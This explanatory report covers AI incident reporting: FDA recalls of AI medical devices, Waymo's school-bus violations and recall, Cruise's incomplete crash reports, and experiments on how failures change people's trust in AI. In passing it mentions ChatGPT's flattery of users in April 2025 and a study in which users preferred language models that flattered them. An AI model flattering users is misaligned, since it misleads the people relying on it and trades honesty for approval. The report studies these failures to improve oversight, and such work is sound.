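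A useless device may produce no reports, because doctors may just ignore a tool that doesn't help them, and neither they nor the manufacturer would normally think of that as an adverse event. Sometimes the tool's answer is right but people misread it. For instance, a program might state a patient's risk as log odds, a scale that few people can convert to a probability in their heads.

Babic and colleagues suggest that manufacturers send the FDA an update every three months if they have significantly changed the training data or if the device is now used under different conditions. These updates could also cover performance in different groups and check whether similar patients get similar results. They would catch more problems than individual reports do, but they need reliable diagnoses to compare with the device's results. Hospitals may not know the correct diagnosis for months, and someone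 has to pay to collect it. A manufacturer may also not know that the patients have changed.

The researchers also discuss labels, like those on food, that would describe the patients a manufacturer trained and tested its device on. A doctor who saw that a device had been tested only on, say, middle-aged white men in New York could be more careful with other patients, though a label cannot detect drift.

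### Recalls without earlier reports

Comparing reports with recalls gives some idea of what the reports miss. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) examined 903 devices that the FDA had authorised by the end of August 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and half of the recalls came within 458 days of authorisation.

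The researchers searched MAUDE and a collection of manufacturers' safety notices from 18 European countries, and found nothing in either about 22 of the 43 recalled devices. They searched by device and manufacturer name, so they may have missed some records. Still, manufacturers seem to have often learned of serious problems in other ways, such as their own tests or complaints that never became public reports. The study does not establish whether the records for the other 21 devices came before the recall, so fewer than 21 may have had a public warning beforehand.

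The records are informative when they exist. Manufacturers had recalled eight of the 16 devices that appeared in both sources, compared with 22 of the 826 (2.7%) that appeared in neither.

Ren and colleagues emphasise the link between recalls and missing clinical evidence. Manufacturers recalled 2.6% of the devices with a clinical performance study, 7.8% of those without one, and 7.2% of those for which this information was missing. After adjusting for other differences between the devices, however, the researchers estimated that missing information raised the risk of recall by only 39%. This result is weak because the plausible values range from a 16% reduction to a risk three and a half times as high.

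The difference between software alone and software combined with hardware is clearer. The combined products had about 4.5 times the risk of recall, with a plausible range from 1.9 to 10.7. The whole explanation may be that hardware adds parts that can break. But a broken part is also easier to notice than a wrong prediction, so some faults in the software-only products may have gone undetected.

### Carrying the model over to general-purpose AI

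Despite these weaknesses, Stanford researchers Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) argue in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* for a similar system for general-purpose AI. They start from the problem that regulators know far less than developers and do not know which risks to look for. Adverse event reports can reveal a danger that nobody specified in advance. A reporting system also costs a regulator less to run than licensing or regular audits, which matters for agencies with small budgets.

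The researchers reviewed 21 studies of reporting systems and examined the design of 11 systems, mostly American government ones. They recommend that the main developers report a few clearly defined, severe events, while businesses and individual users can report anything else voluntarily. Developers would have a safe harbour unless they were wilfully negligent. Regulators would revise the definitions as they learned more, and the public would have access to anonymised data.

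Public data can let outsiders find what a regulator has missed. In a US project called RADAR, academics studied incident data and individual cases of harm from medicines. They identified adverse reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials and routine reporting had not detected. Their work led to warnings and changes to drug labels.

Requiring reports of only severe events at first could keep many minor reports from hiding the urgent ones, but the medical evidence suggests that such a narrow duty would miss many problems. ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 and the misrouted Claude requests that August affected many people slightly, and few of their conversations would have counted as a severe event. Regulators would have to find such faults by pooling voluntary reports. Gailmard and colleagues also propose reporting AI failures in medical devices through the FDA's existing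 channels. This would avoid duplicate reports, but the FDA would first need to add details such as the model version to its reports and insist that they include the location.

They acknowledge some of these limits, including the lack of figures on use and people's inability to report events they don't recognise. Concentrating on a few severe events could also draw attention away from existing problems such as bias and towards speculative dangers.

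Malfunctions are also easier to identify in medical devices than in chatbots. The feeding tube software has one intended use, which gives engineers a standard for judging it. A chatbot has no single intended use and may help the same person with a contract, a recipe and a divorce. A document such as OpenAI's Model Spec can supply part of the missing standard, but it cannot define a correct answer for every task.

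Because chatbots have no fixed use, it is also harder to approve their updates in advance. The FDA asks for a plan that lists a few specific changes and a test for each, but one chatbot update can alter behaviour on thousands of tasks, and changes tested separately can interact, as they did in OpenAI's April 2025 update. Many of the incidents at AI laboratories in 2026 also involved behaviour that nobody had predicted, so no plan would have listed the fix.

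A device manufacturer usually knows which hospitals have its product, can contact them, and can ask trained staff what happened. The glucose monitor is closer to a chatbot because the manufacturer sells it directly to consumers, and its unanswered messages show how hard it can be to investigate a fault at home. A chatbot's developer has an advantage if it keeps the conversation, though privacy rules may prevent staff from reading it.

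The FDA can also refuse a plan and take action against a manufacturer that ignores one. AI developers mostly choose their own thresholds, but they could still borrow the practice of setting them before seeing the results. OpenAI released its August 2026 ChatGPT update because tests with real users looked good, despite a worse score in its self-harm simulation. If it had published a minimum score beforehand, and a rule for what to do when two tests disagreed, outsiders could have checked whether it followed its own standard, though nobody outside the company could have stopped the release if it didn't.

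## Waymo and the school buses: when the first fix does not hold

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs driverless taxis in several US cities. In the autumn of 2025 its cars repeatedly passed school buses stopped to let children on or off, which every US state forbids. Waymo changed its software in November, but more violations followed. A year later the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, was still asking whether the fix had worked. A school district in Austin, Texas, had cameras on its buses, so Waymo could not check its fix in private the way OpenAI and Anthropic mostly could.

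### Who noticed

When a US school bus stops for children, it flashes red lights and swings out a stop sign. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached a stopped bus from the side, halted, and then drove around the front of it and down its other side while children were getting off. A local television station broadcast a video of the incident. Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway its car was leaving, and that the lights and stop sign were not visible from there, according to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*.

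NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), lists one incident reported by the media and none reported by the manufacturer. The agency thought there had probably been others, since Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week.

The Austin school district had recorded many violations by Waymo vehicles. It had put cameras on all 519 of its buses in 2024, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Under a city ordinance, violation notices go by post to the car's registered owner, as FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* explains. Because Waymo owns its whole fleet, the company that could change the software received dated reports backed by video, without anyone having to find a complaints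 form.

Waymo's own monitoring had also recorded a car on 22 September that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the stop arm had folded away. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found a cause.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes an interaction between two parts of the driving software. One, which had been there for some time, keeps the car out of the way of priority vehicles such as buses. The other predicts what nearby vehicles will do next, and Waymo changed it in a release dated 20 August that reached most cars in mid-September. After the change, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking the bus, and the car moved off to clear the way.

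### The hotfix and the violations after it

On 30 October, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a fix immediately, outside the normal schedule. Engineers installed it in stages between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritized getting out of the way over staying stopped for a school bus.

On 5 November, the day the installation began, Waymo wrote to the school district, saying that software updates were in place to resolve the problem. The district replied on 20 November with *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (Austin ISD, 2025). It had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, five of them after Waymo's letter. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

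| Date | Waymo | Violations counted in Austin |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November 2025 | Tells the district that updates are in place | 14 |
| 17 November 2025 | Finishes installing the hotfix | 19 |
| 1 December 2025 | | 20 |
| 10 December 2025 | Files a recall and says its cars now do better than human drivers | At least 20 |
| Mid-January 2026 | | 24 |

The district concluded that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". But the 19 videos date from 19 August to 14 November, so all five violations after the letter happened while Waymo was still installing the hotfix. Some or all of those cars may have been running the old software. These five violations show that Waymo reassured the district too early. The violations after 17 November are better evidence of whether the fix worked.

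The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 14 November, then five in the eight weeks from 17 November to mid-January, or 0.6 a week. Those eight weeks included the Thanksgiving and Christmas holidays. If schools were open for five and a half of them, the later rate was 0.9 per school week. At the old rate, the district would have expected about eight violations in that time, and chance alone would have produced five or fewer about one time in six. The counts are therefore too small to show whether the hotfix helped. If Waymo had more cars on Austin's roads by then, the weekly rate would also understate any improvement.

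One of the January cases had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, a federal agency that investigates accidents, described it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person in Michigan who advises the cars: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

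The November change dealt with how the software weighed two priorities, so it could not have prevented this failure, which came from a person's wrong answer, even though it looked to a parent like the same failure as in September. A test built from an incident could have passed every time if it covered only the software driving alone. Preventing this failure would take a change to the remote assistance, such as a second opinion before any car passes a bus.

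The district had also tried to help Waymo test its cars. In early December it lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses from different makers, and Waymo brought two cars for four hours. Two or three more violations followed the test. The whole fleet was producing only about one recorded violation a week, so two cars could easily have gone four hours without one.

### The request to stop

In its November letter, the district also asked Waymo to take its cars off the road when children travel to and from school, about eight hours a day, until it could guarantee the cars would obey the law. Waymo refused, a district spokesman told CBS News (*U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025).

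Waymo has since restricted its service over other faults. In spring 2026, after its cars had trouble around construction zones, it restricted freeway driving while it looked for the causes (Waymo, 2026). It began installing new software on 16 June and started to return to freeways nine days later. According to NHTSA (2026), Waymo also limited operations in bad weather while it was still developing a remedy for a fault that let cars drive into standing water.

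One argument for keeping the service running in Austin is that some passengers would otherwise have switched to cars with human drivers, who also pass school buses. On 12 January, five other vehicles passed the same bus that the Waymo car did. Whether a pause would have made children safer depends on which kind of driver passes stopped buses more often, and Waymo had not published a rate that would show this.

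### A recall with nothing to send back

In an ordinary recall, a carmaker that finds a safety defect reports it to NHTSA, writes to the owners and repairs their cars free of charge. Much of the difficulty is getting owners to bring the cars in. Waymo had already updated all 3,067 driving systems covered by its recall before it filed the recall. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked in an email whether Waymo had a fix and would file a recall for it (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo's safety board decided on 2 December to file one, and the company did so on 10 December.

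The filing was still useful because it recorded what had gone wrong, what Waymo had changed, and the date by which every car had the change. NHTSA could later check whether incidents happened before or after that date.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the recall's remedy was good enough. NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). It has not yet found that the remedy failed. It is also examining what caused the later incidents, and can press for a new or wider recall if the remedy fell short.

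A manufacturer that fixes a defect with a software update can report that every car has been repaired on the day it files the recall. That completion rate is useful when the repair is a new airbag that engineers know will work. In the school bus case, it meant only that every Waymo car had the new software.

Waymo sent no recall notices because it owned all the recalled cars. The rules are meant to warn the owner of a defective car, but here the people at risk were children outside it. Parents and bus drivers had to rely on the news and the district.

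EcoloAuto's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées* adds that Waymo would welcome further discussion of how recalls should work for software that changes over time. The company has a point, because a recall describes one version of the software and its cars have probably run many others since. But if regulators looked only at the latest version, they would never learn whether a company's earlier claimed fixes had worked.

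### Who should count the recurrences

KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025) reports that, on the day of the recall, Waymo's chief safety officer said the updates finished by 17 November had improved performance "to a level better than human drivers". By then, the district had already counted a violation that happened after the updates. Waymo's recall report listed 12 citations, all dated between 25 September and 14 November, so anyone who read only that report would have thought the problem was over.

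Waymo may have been accurate, because it counted only citations it had linked to the fault in the recall, and could have left out later ones that had other causes, as the January case did. Engineers need to sort incidents by cause, but this is a poor way to decide whether a problem has been solved, since a developer can explain each recurrence as something new. Counting every car that passes a stopped bus, whatever the reason, avoids this, and someone other than the developer should keep the count.

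Outsiders' counts also have problems. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), a post on a website that tracks AI failures, notes that NHTSA's summary lists eight citations from the Austin district and marks the total number of incidents as confidential. The district had counted 24 violations by January, and Atlanta's schools knew of six in December. The Austin district also sees only incidents involving its own buses and can't tell which software version a car was running. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent to Waymo on 3 December, asked for the software version in each incident and how Waymo had first learned of the incident. Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 a day if it did not answer fully.

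Waymo now says it has received no citations since March 2026. Austin had more than ten school weeks between March and November. If violations had continued at 0.9 per school week, the chance of none in ten school weeks would be about 1 in 8,000. So if Waymo's statement is right, luck is a very unlikely explanation, and some later change probably worked.

Reports can also stop for other reasons, such as cars avoiding the buses' routes or the district changing how it reviews its videos. A lack of reports confirms a fix only if the same people are still checking and the cars still encounter buses. The district could resolve most of this uncertainty by publishing its own count for the same months.

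### Twelve incidents out of how many?

To show whether Waymo's cars were better than human drivers, even a perfect count would have to be divided by the number of times the cars met a stopped school bus. In its December request, NHTSA asked for this figure for every vehicle.

The next table pairs the 12 citations in the recall report with two invented numbers of encounters and compares the results with human drivers, who we assume illegally pass one in every 1,000 stopped buses they meet.

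| | 10,000 encounters | 1,000,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 12 | 12 |
| Rate | 1 in 833 | 1 in 83,333 |
| Compared with human drivers | 20% higher | 99% lower |

The same 12 incidents could support a case for taking the cars off the road or for putting more of them on it.

The failure rate should also be calculated per encounter with a stopped school bus, rather than per mile. At two million miles a week, Waymo's fleet drove about 14 million miles between the first and last of the 12 citations, or fewer than one citation per million miles. That figure understates how often the cars fail when they meet a stopped school bus, because they are nowhere near one for most of those miles, and at night or in August they may not meet one at all. The incidents and the encounters must also come from the same places. If only Austin's cameras can produce a citation, dividing by encounters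 in every city makes the rate look too low.

Austin's school district now records a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year by all drivers, according to School Transportation News. If half of them happen before mid-January, Waymo's 24 were about 0.7% of the passes in that period. In that case, Waymo's cars did better than other drivers only if they made up more than 0.7% of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Waymo's claim could well be true, but its December statement included no figures that would let anyone check it.

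### NHTSA's standing order and crash rates per mile

Crashes are easier to count because companies have to report them. In June 2021, NHTSA issued a standing general order that applies to makers and operators of cars with automated driving or advanced driver assistance. These companies must report certain crashes if the system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

At first, companies had one day to report a serious crash, such as one in which someone died or went to hospital, an airbag opened, or the car hit a pedestrian or cyclist. They then had to file an update on the tenth day. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 replaced both reports with one due within five days. Companies report less serious crashes of driverless cars monthly, and the amendment limited these reports to crashes with more than about $1,000 of property damage. NHTSA wanted to reduce duplicate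 paperwork, but it may now hear of a serious crash four days later than before.

In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo reported minor injuries, and NHTSA opened an investigation. The order covers this crash because the car hit a pedestrian, but it does not cover a car that illegally passes a school bus without hitting anyone, even though the car might have killed someone. Waymo could therefore have had all 24 violations in Austin without having to report any of them.

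The order also gives NHTSA crash reports but not the number of miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from the reports alone. Waymo voluntarily publishes its own rate on a public website. It divides its crashes by the miles its cars have driven without a human at the wheel, and compares the result with an estimate for human drivers in the same cities. In December 2025 it claimed 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, and 92% fewer with injuries to pedestrians. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) notes that two independent analyses supported Waymo's claim to be safer than human drivers.

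A rate per mile is a sensible measure for crashes, which can happen almost anywhere on a journey. The human crash rate is harder to estimate, because people don't report every minor crash to the police and the estimate has to cover similar roads. Deaths are too rare for a firm comparison at this scale. US roads have a little over one death per 100 million miles driven, and Waymo passed 100 million miles only in July 2025, so by then a fleet with an average human record would have been expected to have about one.

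When reporters asked about school buses, Waymo repeatedly cited its low rate of pedestrian injuries. A car that rarely injures pedestrians can still be bad at waiting for school buses, so a parent deciding how far to trust it at the bus stop needs to know how often it fails to wait as well as how often it injures people.

### Public reports compared with mandatory data

Many AI systems are not covered by a standing order and have no cameras, so researchers often depend on databases built from news stories and other public reports. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML 2026, Abraham, Chen and colleagues tested how well one of these, the AI Incident Database, tracks risk. They borrowed a method from epidemic surveillance and divided the life of an AI risk into six phases. They inferred the phases for autonomous vehicles from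 the database alone and compared them with data that companies must submit to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV).

The two barely agreed. The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which subtracts the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of cases in which the two sources agree, and pₑ is the share in which they would agree by chance. Kappa was 0.062, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance.

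A simpler, invented case with two phases shows how low that is. Suppose each source labels 60 of 100 months "stable" and the other 40 "rising". If the labels were unrelated, both sources would label about 36 months "stable" (0.6 × 0.6) and about 16 "rising" (0.4 × 0.4), so they would agree in 52. If they actually agree in 55, kappa is (0.55 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52), or about 0.06. Someone who saw only the 55% agreement rate might think the database was somewhat useful.

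Abraham and colleagues explain that counts of public incidents reflect the scale of deployment, reporting delays and media attention as well as the true rate of harm. In the school bus case, NHTSA's file held one incident on 17 October 2025, taken from a news report, although Austin's cameras had been recording violations for weeks. Most of the press coverage came in December, after the hotfix. A database built from that coverage would have shown a problem that was small in October and growing in December, while Austin's weekly count was flat or falling.

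The low kappa applies to phases derived from the database with a statistical method, and the individual reports may still be accurate. Experts who read the same data found turning points that the method did not detect.

### Cruise in 2023

Mandatory reports help only if they are complete. Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors, was Waymo's main rival until a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which hit her and stopped. The car then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet.

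Cruise met officials the next day and played them a video of the crash. A law firm Cruise later hired concluded that a poor internet connection had interrupted the video in some meetings, and that Cruise's staff had not mentioned the dragging to the officials, although many of the staff knew about it. Cruise also left the dragging out of its first reports to NHTSA under the standing order.

California's DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly because it believed the company had withheld the end of the video. Cruise denied this. Two days later it stopped its driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a crash, and lost its chief executive. In 2024 it agreed to pay $1.5 million to NHTSA over the incomplete reports, and another $500,000 to settle a criminal charge of submitting a false report. General Motors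 stopped funding the taxi business that December.

The software change in the recall may have been good, but by then regulators had little reason to take Cruise's word for it. The DMV said it had learned of the dragging from another government agency.

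## Experiments on trust after people see or read about a failure

California's regulators stopped believing Cruise and suspended its permits. Ordinary users' reactions to a failure are harder to establish. OpenAI and Anthropic explained their 2025 failures without giving figures for how much people had relied on ChatGPT or Claude before and after. Researchers have measured such changes in experiments, though mostly with much simpler systems.

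### Measuring reliance

The easiest way to measure trust is to ask people about it, but their answers may not match their behaviour. *Trust Us*, by Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, gives the example of a driver who claims to trust a navigation system to find the best route in rush hour but takes the usual road anyway. Researchers therefore also record decisions, such as whether people accept a system's answer, change their own to match it, or bet money on it.

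Suppose a lawyer puts 100 contract questions to an assistant that answers 80 of them correctly (the numbers are invented):

| | Assistant right | Assistant wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| She accepts the answer | 68 | 12 | 80 |
| She rejects the answer | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

A user who accepts 12 of an assistant's 20 wrong answers and rejects 12 of its 80 right ones has an overreliance rate of 60% and an underreliance rate of 15%. She accepted 80 of the 100 answers, which matches the assistant's 80% accuracy, so a researcher who counted only acceptances would think her trust was well calibrated. But she made the correct decision on 76 answers, and would have done so on 80 by accepting everything.

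If a failure makes a user accept fewer of a model's answers, that could be good or bad, depending on whether the answers they now reject are wrong.

### Giving up on the better forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people abandon a system too readily after seeing it make mistakes. In five experiments with 2,367 participants in total, people predicted either how successful business students had been or how US states ranked by number of airline passengers. A statistical model made the same predictions, and people's errors were 15–29% larger than the model's for the students and 90–97% larger for the states.

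In four of the experiments, the researchers split participants into four groups. The first group saw the model's forecasts next to the true results, the second saw a human's forecasts, usually the participant's own, next to the true results, the third saw both, and the fourth saw neither. All participants then chose whether the model or the human would make the forecasts that determined their bonus.

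In all four experiments, people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. This included people who had seen both forecasters, even though 83% of them had seen the model beat the human. The published tests imply small to moderate effects. Measured by φ = √(χ²/N), where 0 means no link and 1 a perfect one, the difference between people who saw both forecasters and people who never saw the model was 0.38 and 0.23 in the two experiments about students, and 0.12 and 0.15 in the two about airline passengers. In one of the airline experiments, chance could explain the difference among people who had seen the model win.

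Seeing the model's results made people's beliefs about it more accurate but their decisions worse. In the first experiment, the model came within five percentiles of a student's true rank about 18% of the time. People who had seen neither forecaster guessed 47%, while people who had seen only the model guessed 28%. But they also needed to judge the human forecasters, who came that close only about 14% of the time. In the largest experiment, even among people who thought the model would make more perfect predictions than they would, 63% of those who had not seen its results chose it, compared with 55% of those who had. Users therefore need to know both how often a system fails and how it compares with what they would do without it.

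People can be receptive to algorithms at first, and seeing results can increase their trust. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, found that people gave more weight to a prediction when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (2021), trust generally rose as people saw an accurate system perform, but it dropped on the next task when following the system's advice had made someone do worse.

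The forecasting experiments may also exaggerate what happens in ordinary use, because participants had to choose one forecaster for every paid round. A lawyer, by contrast, can keep using an assistant and check only the answers that worry her.

### Stated and observed accuracy

Users often see a published accuracy figure before they see a system work. Yin, Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested how much that figure affects their trust. In the first experiment, 1,994 people guessed, for each of 40 real speed dates, whether one person had wanted to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could change their guess. All five groups of participants saw the same predictions, but the researchers told four groups that the model had been right 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of the time on earlier data, and gave the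 fifth no figure.

People followed the model more often if the researchers had given them a high figure for its accuracy. Halfway through, everyone learned their own score and the model's, which was 80%, and the stated accuracy then had much less effect. The table gives η², the share of the variation between people that the stated accuracy accounts for.

| What the researchers measured | Before feedback | After feedback |
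|---|---|---|
| How often people's final prediction agreed with the model's | 3.6% | 0.7% |
| How often people who disagreed switched to the model's prediction | 6.1% | 1.4% |
| How much people said they trusted the model | 4.9% | 0.8% |

The effects are clear but small, so most of the differences between people had other causes. Stated trust and behaviour changed together here, which makes the self-reports more believable. None of the three measures distinguishes overreliance from underreliance, because agreeing with a wrong prediction counts the same as agreeing with a right one.

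In a second experiment with 757 people, the model scored either 55% or 100% in the first half. Whether people had started with a claim of 60% or 90% still made a difference after a perfect score, but had no detectable effect after a score of 55%. A third experiment, with 1,042 people, confirmed that the observed score affected how often people followed the model afterwards, whatever the researchers had claimed at the start.

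People may find it easier to respond sensibly to a rate than to a series of failures. Participants in the speed-dating experiments saw the model's record as a single number and adjusted their trust in the right direction, whereas many in the forecasting experiments gave up on the better forecaster after watching its errors one at a time. The comparison is only suggestive because the tasks and choices also differed.

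### Confident errors and slow recovery

In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) studied what happens when an AI system displays the wrong level of confidence in its answers. Participants saw 60 questions, each with a simulated AI system's answer and confidence level. They judged whether each answer was right, bet up to 10 cents on their judgement, and then learned whether they were correct. The questions had fictional premises because people had looked up the answers in a trial that used real questions.

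The system was normally right 70% of the time, and its confidence was higher when it was right. For one group, it answered questions 11 to 15 incorrectly with 70–100% confidence. The display then worked properly for the remaining 45 questions. This group bet an average of 5 cents and judged 78% of the answers correctly, compared with 7 cents and 89% in the group that saw no such errors.

The researchers then varied the number of confident errors:

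| Confident errors | Average bet, up to question 40 | Average bet, after question 40 | Correct judgements, after question 40 | Earnings per question after the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.6¢ | 6.8¢ | 92% | 5.3¢ |
| 1 | 6.2¢ | 6.4¢ | 88% | 4.8¢ |
| 3 | 5.9¢ | 5.9¢ | 82% | 5.0¢ |
| 5 | 5.4¢ | 5.3¢ | 90% | 4.0¢ |
| 7 | 5.5¢ | 5.5¢ | 86% | 3.7¢ |
| 9 | 5.6¢ | 5.8¢ | 84% | 2.9¢ |

A single error had no statistically clear effect on bets. After five errors, people still bet 22% less than the error-free group more than 25 questions later, even though they could again tell right answers from wrong ones almost as well.

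Some of this caution was reasonable. Under the rules the researchers used to generate the answers, a participant who tallied the answers with more than 55% confidence would have found about half of them right just after the five errors, and about 85% right by the end. Without the errors, all of them would have been right. So the participant should have ended up a little more careful than someone who saw no errors, but much less careful than at question 15. However, the bets hardly changed.

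The bets are also an imperfect measure of trust in the system. Participants bet on their own verdict, so a low bet might mean they doubted their ability to read the display.

Underconfidence did less harm than overconfidence. After the system gave five right answers with only 10–40% confidence, people's bets fell by less, but they still earned 4.2 cents per question instead of 5.2.

### Distrust that spreads to other tasks

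After a failure, a user may lose trust in the system only on the task that went wrong, or on other tasks too. Dhuliawala and colleagues tested this by mixing trivia and mathematics questions and having the system give confident wrong answers to only one kind. Bets fell by 0.94 cents on that kind and by 0.53 cents on the other, although the system was no worse at the other kind. The researchers labelled each question by kind, which made the two easier to tell apart. Questions aren't labelled in ordinary use, so distrust might spread further there.

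Users can catch more errors by lowering their trust only on the tasks an assistant does badly than by lowering it equally on every task. In a hypothetical case, a lawyer's AI assistant gets 20 of 100 contract questions wrong and mistranslates 3 of 100 letters. She has time to check half of the 200 answers, and checking a wrong answer always reveals the error. If she checks half of each kind, she should catch about 11 or 12 of the 23 errors. If she checks all the contract answers and none of the letters, she catches 20 with the same amount of checking.

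### Repairing trust

After a failure, a developer can apologise, explain what happened, announce a fix or give users a better way to spot errors. These responses can restore trust for different reasons.

An apology may show that the developer accepts responsibility, but it contains no information about how often the system will fail. When users rely on the system more after an apology alone, that is an improvement only if they had become too distrustful. None of the experiments described so far tested apologies, so this is an inference.

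An explanation can be more useful if it tells users when the fault occurs. Someone who learns that an assistant misreads scanned contracts can keep trusting it with typed ones. But an explanation can also raise users' trust without improving the system. Nourani (2019) notes that trust in a system may rise or fall with how appropriate its reasons seem to the user, apart from how often it is right. A plausible explanation of a fault could likewise reassure users even if the developer has misidentified the cause.

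The speed-dating experiments give the best indication of how announcing a fix affects reliance. People followed the model more when told it was 95% accurate than when told it was 60% accurate, although the predictions were identical. Announcing that a fault is fixed could likewise increase reliance whether or not the repair worked. The experiments also suggest that an announcement would influence new users more than people who had used the system enough to form their own view. Waymo claimed to have fixed a fault in its letter of 5 November 2025 to the Austin school district, and the district could check the claim only because it had cameras.

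Exaggerating a fix may also backfire. When Yin and colleagues looked at how individuals changed their minds, people seemed to compare the model's score with their own and to trust it more if it had done better, unless it scored far below its stated accuracy. Suppose a repair raises an assistant's accuracy from 80% to 88%, and a user working alone would manage 75%, so she should use the assistant. If the developer claims 99% instead of 88%, she may feel misled and stop using it. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so the finding needs a proper test.

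Unlike the other repairs, a confidence display helps users decide which answers to doubt. In the betting game, people who saw no confident errors judged about 90% of the answers correctly, although the system was right only 70% of the time. That was close to the best possible result, since some right and wrong answers had the same confidence level. But five confident errors undid much of the benefit, so a developer that adds such a display after an incident should first test it on the task that failed. Dhuliawala and colleagues mention an earlier study in which deliberately inaccurate confidence levels improved people's joint results with an AI system. That study did not follow trust over time, and users who noticed the distortion might stop believing the display.

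Developers can also give users more control. In a later paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts. Some adjustments will make a good forecast worse, but that may still be better than users abandoning the algorithm.

### Language models and longer use

These findings may not carry over directly to chatbots. Participants in the experiments learned how accurate the system was, after each answer or in a summary. Someone who asks a chatbot for business advice may not find out for months, if ever, whether the advice was good. A failure that users don't notice cannot lower their trust. In the *Science* experiments on language models that flatter users, people even preferred the models that harmed them.

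In the betting game, the confident errors always began at question 11 and never cost more than 10 cents each. Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both the timing and the seriousness of errors in a study of 364 people, who evaluated an AI classifier for military security or social media moderation. The classifier made serious or minor errors at the beginning, at the end, at random or not at all. However, a classifier's mistakes are easier to recognise than those in a fluent paragraph.

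The betting game lasted 6.7 minutes on average, whereas one of the Claude Code faults of 2026 lasted 34 days. Dhuliawala and colleagues think longer gaps between uses might soften people's reactions. But someone who encounters a fault every working day for a month has far more bad experiences than any participant did. The system may also have changed by the time the user returns, which makes old experience a poorer guide.

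Developers could use records they already have to study how failures affect trust. A coding tool can log whether a programmer keeps or undoes its changes. After fixing the routing fault of August 2025, for example, Anthropic could have compared how often affected and unaffected Claude Code users kept Claude's changes. Unaffected users could only have read about the fault, so the comparison would have helped separate the effect of experiencing a failure from the effect of reading about one. Heavy users were more likely to be affected, so Anthropic would have had to compare people who used the tool about equally.

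### Reading incident reports

People can hear about far more failures than they experience. The AI Incident Database held 6,173 reports by May 2026 (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*). Someone who browses it sees thousands of failures but not the times the same systems worked.

Dorton and Stanley (2024), in *Evidence-Based List of Exploratory Questions for Artificial Intelligence Trust Engineering (ELATE)*, used the database to study how people lose trust. They kept 30 incidents in which they could identify who had lost trust and in which system, for example because an organisation had suspended the system's use. They made one exception, for an incident in which a driver had expressed high trust in a vehicle's AI before dying in the vehicle. They added eight interviews with people who used AI in defence, intelligence, aviation or healthcare, and 29 items of evidence from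 earlier publications. They used this evidence to draw up 53 topics for developers to consider, each with questions.

One interviewee described a new version of an AI system that no longer displayed the raw data. The change angered users, who had relied on small signals in the data to see what the AI was missing. Losing this way to check the system could lower their trust even if the new version was more accurate.

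Dorton and Stanley looked for cases in which trust had fallen, so their collection cannot show how often an incident lowers trust. It also covers people close to the events, who may react differently from people who only read about them.

In *Evaluating Generative AI Incidents*, Kox and Beretta had 139 people read five short descriptions of incidents involving generative AI, and measured their attitudes to AI and trust in chatbots before and after. Both measures are general, so a change in either would not show whether readers had become more careful only with the kind of task described or with all tasks. To find out, researchers would have to give readers AI answers on affected and unaffected tasks and record which ones they accepted.

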